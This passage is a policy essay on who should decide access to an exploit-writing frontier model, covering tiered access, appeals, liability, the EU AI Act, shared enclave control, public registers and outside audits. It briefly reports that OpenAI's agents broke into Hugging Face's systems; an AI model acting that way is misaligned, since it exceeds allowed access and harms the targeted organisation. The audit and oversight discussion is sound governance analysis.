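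Open-weight models offer some insurance because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. In July the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report its results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control in 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 20 on average for the most capable |
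| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

These results show a considerable gap in July, but the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the table suggests. The tests also measured only attacks, and a defender who needs to analyse malware or review code may find an open-weight model good enough, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. Open-weight models are also politically risky as insurance, because the leading ones now come from Chinese companies and an ally of the United States may come under pressure not to use them.

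Some foreign organisations got early access to Mythos Preview, including the UK AI Security Institute, BT and, according to press reports, partners in France. The institute used its access to measure how dangerous the model was, which is useful to the British government but does not fix the software used by organisations such as hospitals. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury responded to Mythos with a joint statement, according to the newsletter techieray.

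The European Commission responded as a regulator, relying on the cybersecurity duties that EU law already imposes on providers of general-purpose models and supporting a staged release. These duties give the Commission leverage over companies that want to sell in Europe, but they can't force the US government to let a model leave the country. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. If it does, even the British institute's early access may depend on permission from American officials.

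### Who should have the last word

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) makes the case for the government in the Pentagon dispute. It argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Officials may also know of threats they can't describe to a supplier. And if Anthropic may forbid autonomous weapons because it thinks them unsafe, another company might forbid a use that most people would want, such as defending an ally the company dislikes.

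Accountability is a weaker argument when voters can't see what the government does or why. An "all lawful uses" clause lets the Pentagon make the first judgment about what is lawful, often in secret, and courts may not hear of a mistake for years. The June ban had the same defect. The officials who imposed it answered to an elected president, but they published neither the order nor the evidence.

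A supplier's right to refuse is not equally strong in the two disputed uses. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian is largely a technical question, and Anthropic is well placed to answer it. Its objection should end if a later model proves reliable enough. How much the state may watch its citizens is a political question on which an AI company has no special standing. Anthropic argues that the law has not kept up, which is a reason for Congress to change it. Until Congress does, refusing at least avoids making the surveillance easier.

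When other suppliers exist, one company's refusal can delay a military use or make it more expensive, but seldom prevents it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the ultimatum expired. A refusal amounts to a veto only if the military has no adequate substitute or can't replace a model quickly. The government can reduce that risk by using more than one supplier and agreeing in advance how to switch between them.

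The government has a good claim to decide which models are too dangerous to distribute, provided it acts under a published law, gives its reasons, and allows appeals. It should also be free to stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. Punishing the company's unrelated business is much harder to justify. A supplier that could lose billions of dollars by refusing a contract will probably agree to it even when its engineers believe the model isn't ready, and the soldiers who depend on the model would be the ones harmed if it failed.

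## Holding the developer to account for its choices

Suppose five volunteers maintain an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. Automated scans have found eighty suspected flaws in it, and the volunteers want Claude Mythos to write exploits to show which ones an attacker could use. They register as a non-profit and apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. Anthropic refuses them, but in the same week it approves the red team of a large bank whose mobile app includes the library. The bank's testers can then have the model write exploits for the library even though its maintainers can't.

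Anthropic may be right to refuse the volunteers access to the model. They work on their own laptops, which a thief could break into, and nobody has checked their backgrounds. But the refusal may also be wrong, because the volunteers know the library's code best and their repairs can reach every product that uses it. Anthropic alone makes this decision, though it affects everyone whose phone contains the library.

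People affected by such a decision are more likely to accept it if someone can notice a mistake and correct it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control over AI much as I have described, requiring that identifiable people be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while that still makes a difference. They worry that nobody can stop a company from building or deploying a dangerous model. An access programme can fail in a similar way by approving a thief, but it can also fail by refusing people who would have done good.

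### The case for and against the developer

Anthropic knows from its own tests what Mythos can do and how well its classifiers work. It can see how approved users behave and cut off a suspicious account. Shevlane saw the same advantages in OpenAI's handling of GPT-3, which let OpenAI enforce rules such as a ban on targeted political advertising. An outside body would first have to get the test results and usage information from the company. A committee that met once a month couldn't match Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access.

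These advantages matter most when someone has to act quickly, and much less a month after a refusal, when the volunteers want to know whether it was fair.

The main objection to letting the developer decide is that the public never gave it this authority. OpenMined, a privacy-technology non-profit, complained in *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* that companies keep "unilateral control" over closed models, and warned against ceding power to "unelected technologists". The developer also doesn't have to publish its reasons, and it has a stake in the outcome. The bank will probably spend far more on Mythos than the volunteers would, and if a volunteer's login leaks, Anthropic will get much of the blame. There is no evidence that Anthropic refuses small applicants for either reason. But an applicant who gets no explanation can't rule it out, and the suspicion is easier to understand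 because Anthropic at first hid its weakening of Fable 5.

### Refusal and withdrawal

Anthropic publishes its criteria for each tier, so the volunteers can read them before applying, but the criteria suit some applicants better than others. According to Anthropic, a security-testing firm can meet the evidence requirement for Red Team Access with one recent credit for a flaw in the CVE catalogue. Volunteers who have repaired dozens of catalogued flaws can't qualify this way because they don't sell testing services, and they lack the proof of a wider security programme that in-house teams need. Applying as individuals wouldn't help, since individuals can get only Defense Access.

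After a refusal, the volunteers keep any lower tier they qualified for and can apply again after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. If the second review met the two-week target, they would have a new answer three weeks after the first. That is soon enough to correct a missing document or an application from the wrong account, but not to set up a paid bug bounty scheme, which must have run for at least twelve months to count.

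Anthropic promises to email applicants a decision or a request for more information, but not to give reasons, so the volunteers may not know what to improve. Its description of the programme mentions no appeal or outside reviewer, so a second application goes back to the company that refused the first. The volunteers can download their application and the terms as a PDF, which would at least give an outside reviewer something to start from.

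Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Without a violation, the clause gives Anthropic no power to cut off a customer for competing with it or criticising it. But Anthropic also judges whether there was a violation. Immediate suspension is sensible when an account looks stolen, because a warning would give the thief time to finish. Immediate suspension could also leave an honest security team without the model during a break-in. It would be fairer for Anthropic to suspend at once and for someone else to review the decision within a few days.

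OpenAI has similar powers to suspend customers, though it is a little more flexible about admitting individuals to its higher tier. An organisation that loses Trusted Access can argue about what its contract allows. Refused applicants have no such contract with either company, and competition law would rarely help them.

### Whether control brings liability

Courts could still hold a developer responsible for the harm its choices cause. Drupal founder Dries Buytaert argues in *Responsibility follows control* that responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the choices that made it possible. A model's developer controls training and release, the maker of a product controls which data and tools the model can reach, and users control deliberate misuse. Several of them may share responsibility for one incident. In Buytaert's example of drunk driving, drivers must stay under the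 alcohol limit, but in many American states a bar can also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

Buytaert was writing mainly about open weights. Under controlled distribution, the developer keeps more control, so by his principle it should bear more responsibility. If an approved tester attacked a hospital, the tester would be to blame for the attack, but Anthropic would be responsible for overlooking any obvious signs of fraud in the application.

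OpenAI requires customers to pay for claims arising from a breach. This is fair when only the customer could have prevented the misuse, but less fair when OpenAI accepted a customer it had good reason to reject.

More liability for developers could make things worse for the volunteers. The victims of a careless approval might sue Anthropic, but volunteers whose library was attacked after Anthropic refused them would have almost no claim, so a cautious company would refuse more applicants. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly warn of surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing sick patients.

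The European Union's AI Act links some legal duties to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions. The provider is usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Its instructions, sales material and technical documents all count as evidence of the intended purpose, so a provider influences its own duties by what it says the system is for. Some purposes, such as screening job applicants, make a system high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

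These duties can move to another firm. Suppose a recruitment company takes a general-purpose assistant that isn't high-risk and sells it for ranking job applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, the recruitment company replaces the original provider as the provider of that high-risk system. The original provider must still supply information and technical help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A ban in the original provider's terms can therefore release it from this duty in Europe, even if the ban doesn't stop the use.

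The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models don't depend on a stated purpose. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

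Buytaert doubts that intended use is a good basis for regulating general-purpose models. He once wanted a software equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, but changed his mind because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has many. He now prefers an approach like car regulation, with separate rules for manufacturers and drivers. Controlled distribution weakens his objection, because a developer that approves a red team for authorised testing has stated a fairly specific use. But the AI Act would hardly help the volunteers, as it gives nobody a right to use a model. Its recitals also indicate that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as the safety components that make a system high-risk.

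### Proposals for outside decision or review

Several proposals would involve outsiders before or after the developer decides. They differ most in whether the outsiders can change the result.

| Proposal | Who decides | What outsiders see | What they can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral third party | An independent body | The application, and whatever evidence about the model the developer must share | Refusals, approvals or both, depending on the agreement |
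| Shared technical control | Several bodies, by vote | Whatever the voting rules require applicants to submit | The developer, if enough of them disagree with it |
| Public register | The developer | A public summary; a supervisor sees the full record | Nothing, unless the supervisor has that power |
| Tiers set by regulation | A regulator or an authorised evaluation body | The developer's evidence about capability, purpose and safety | The developer's choice of tier |
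| Outside audit | The developer | Confidential files and logs within an agreed scope | Nothing, unless a contract or law gives the auditor that power |

### A neutral third party

Shevlane suggested that OpenAI could let a trusted, neutral third party decide which uses of GPT-3 to permit. The third party would be much slower than OpenAI if it decided every case, so it would probably work better as an appeal panel.

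The volunteers would send the panel their application, and Anthropic would have to explain its refusal. The panel might decide that the volunteers' record of repairs was good enough evidence but that their laptops were a real danger. It could then order Anthropic to give them access on machines that a foundation supplied and managed. The panel would review the bank's approval only if outsiders could challenge it, and they can't challenge an approval they don't know about.

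It would be hard to find a neutral body with the right knowledge. The Linux Foundation understands maintainers' needs, but it has accepted money from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff are informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House's own AI task force might not seem neutral to Anthropic either. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with the company, as one of the task force's vice chairs.

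The panel would also need a budget and clear liability rules. If it overruled Anthropic and a volunteer's login then leaked, the panel would be partly responsible under Buytaert's principle.

### Shared technical control

Anthropic could ignore a panel's ruling unless a contract or a law bound it. OpenMined proposes enforcing shared decisions with a secure enclave, a chip that holds a secret key which nobody can read without breaking the chip. The developer encrypts its model so that only this chip can decrypt it. The chip encrypts its working data before storing it in memory, so even the cloud company running the machine can't see what the chip is doing. The chip also produces a fingerprint of the software it is running, so everyone involved can check that the software matches the program they agreed on. They could agree on a program that runs the model only for users whom enough of them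 have approved.

In OpenMined's example, the developer shares control with a national regulator and an ethics committee, and any two of the three can approve a use. The regulator and the committee could together give the volunteers access despite Anthropic's refusal. The bank already has Anthropic's vote, so it would need only one more, from either the regulator or the committee.

OpenMined also describes a version in which an entire country takes part and any two people can approve a use. It says that this would feel like open source because the system would almost never deny a use. A simple calculation shows why it would also admit impostors. Suppose each voter has a 1% chance of wrongly approving a particular impostor, and the voters decide independently. With *n* voters:

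chance of at least two approvals = 1 − 0.99ⁿ − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

The impostor has about a 0.03% chance of getting in with three voters and more than a 99.9% chance with a thousand. A large public vote would therefore need a threshold that rises with the number of voters, and OpenMined suggests requiring a percentage of participants as another option.

Shared control could also slow the response to misuse. If ending access took two votes, Anthropic couldn't close a stolen account by itself. The group could avoid this by letting any member suspend a user for a day or two while the others considered the case.

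OpenMined made the proposal to the Biden administration, when most of the components existed but the complete system didn't. OpenMined thought the technology could be ready for large-scale use in two to three years with enough investment. The enclave enforces whatever rules the group chooses, but a developer would still have to agree to put its best model inside, or be forced to by law.

### A public register of decisions

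A register would be much easier to start, because a developer could create one without anyone's permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which AI companies would record each consequential decision before acting on it. Each entry would name the person who decided and state the evidence, any challenge to the decision, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. A supervisor would read the full register, and the public would see a summary. The company would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld.

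They had in mind decisions about developing and deploying models, which are far fewer than applications for access. Anthropic couldn't have a senior executive sign every refusal, but it could name the person responsible for each tier's criteria, publish totals for routine decisions, and keep a full record whenever an applicant objected. It wouldn't have to name the applicants, since doing so might give attackers a list of organisations with access to exploit-writing tools.

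The entry for the volunteers might read: "Open-source project, five people, refused Red Team Access, insufficient evidence of a security programme." The bank's entry would record an approval with a security certificate as evidence. The volunteers would know what they lacked. If the register contained forty similar refusals, maintainers could argue that the evidence rules didn't suit open-source projects, though nobody would have to give them access.

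Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this limitation. They say a record makes a company answerable, but the company isn't accountable unless the record can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a penalty. They also think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. If Anthropic reversed 30 of 100 contested refusals, its first reviews would look unreliable, but applicants would have good reason to object. If it reversed none, outsiders would want to know whether anyone had seriously reconsidered the refusals.

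### Tiers set by regulation

A regulator could design the tiers instead of the developer. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of AI system. Anyone could use the lowest tier, which is for learning. The middle tier, for research and development, would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. The highest tier, for frontier systems, would be open only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes.

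They rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and record of safety. The highest rating determines the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

For example, a system declared to be for education would get tier 1 for declared use. If its capability belonged in tier 3, the whole system would go into tier 3. This prevents a developer from avoiding controls by declaring a harmless purpose for a dangerous model.

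Toh and Jain compare ways of assigning the tiers. Developers can assign them quickly but without independent verification. Legislatures can set thresholds with more authority, but slowly and crudely. Toh and Jain prefer to have an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify each assignment using published tests and the developer's declarations.

A model that writes exploits as well as Mythos would probably belong in their top tier. The volunteers and the bank would both have to show a legitimate need, responsible organisation and adequate safeguards. The volunteers have a strong need but weak safeguards, so a regulator might refuse them for the same reason Anthropic did. But the volunteers would at least have public criteria to dispute, and a right of appeal if the law included one.

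The United States seems unlikely to adopt such a system soon. In September the vice president said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). A regulator can also be secretive. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews AI.

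The companies have proposed rules of their own. OpenAI published its proposal on 2 June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and Anthropic published its framework eight days later. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan can't block a model's deployment, while in Anthropic's the government can block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. Anthropic has thus accepted that outsiders might overrule its decision to deploy a model. A power to block deployment wouldn't help the volunteers, who need someone who can grant them access.

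### Outside audit

An auditor checks what a company has done without taking over its decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. It finds that even the best current assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

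What an auditor needs depends on the question it is trying to answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits that varied how much of a model's internal workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. More queries and computing power helped more than seeing the model's internals when the auditor was estimating whether the model treated two groups differently. Seeing the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for another one.

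An audit of access decisions would also compare two groups, but it would use application files instead of a model's answers. Suppose Anthropic had approved 150 of 200 large organisations and 60 of 200 small ones. The approval rates would differ by 75% − 30% = 45 percentage points. If these were random samples from a much larger number of applications, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way. With only 20 files from each group and the same rates, it would be about 28 points. The auditor should draw the sample itself, because a company that picked the files could leave out its worst decisions.

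Even a large difference wouldn't prove that Anthropic had been unfair, since large organisations may protect their accounts better. The auditor would have to compare applicants who gave similar evidence. It might find that Anthropic had refused the volunteers because they couldn't describe their background checks, but had accepted the bank's one-line statement that it carried out such checks. That would be a good reason to reconsider the refusal, though the auditor could only recommend doing so.

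An earlier investigation at OpenAI shows how much a company can limit what outsiders learn. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at its offices, in what Goyal and colleagues call the sole external investigation. The researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. If this included the application files, the evaluators could study refusals without negotiating each visit.

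### Audits under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes its main terms. Each company must have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team that makes sure the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator must assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

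These terms don't mention decisions about who receives a model. An auditor could reasonably treat Anthropic's tiers as a control on cybersecurity risk, and test whether someone with Defense Access could get an exploit or whether an impostor could win approval. But the terms give the auditor little reason to look for people Anthropic should have approved. If Anthropic intended to exclude applicants without a security programme, refusing the volunteers would count as the control working. The auditor might even find more fault with the bank's approval than with that refusal, if the bank had exaggerated its safeguards.

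Two audit executives have criticised the accord for setting no rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careless auditors may undercut careful ones. Both executives work for firms that could gain from stricter rules, but the problem is real because each AI company chooses, and presumably pays, its own auditor.

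Stan reports that the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place. The auditors may therefore agree on the scope of their work before they know what standards to apply, and the first audit has no deadline. The companies also promised to announce a roadmap for their technical controls by the end of December. Anthropic could use it to include access decisions in the audit, have the auditor examine refusals as well as approvals, and publish the approval rates for large and small applicants.
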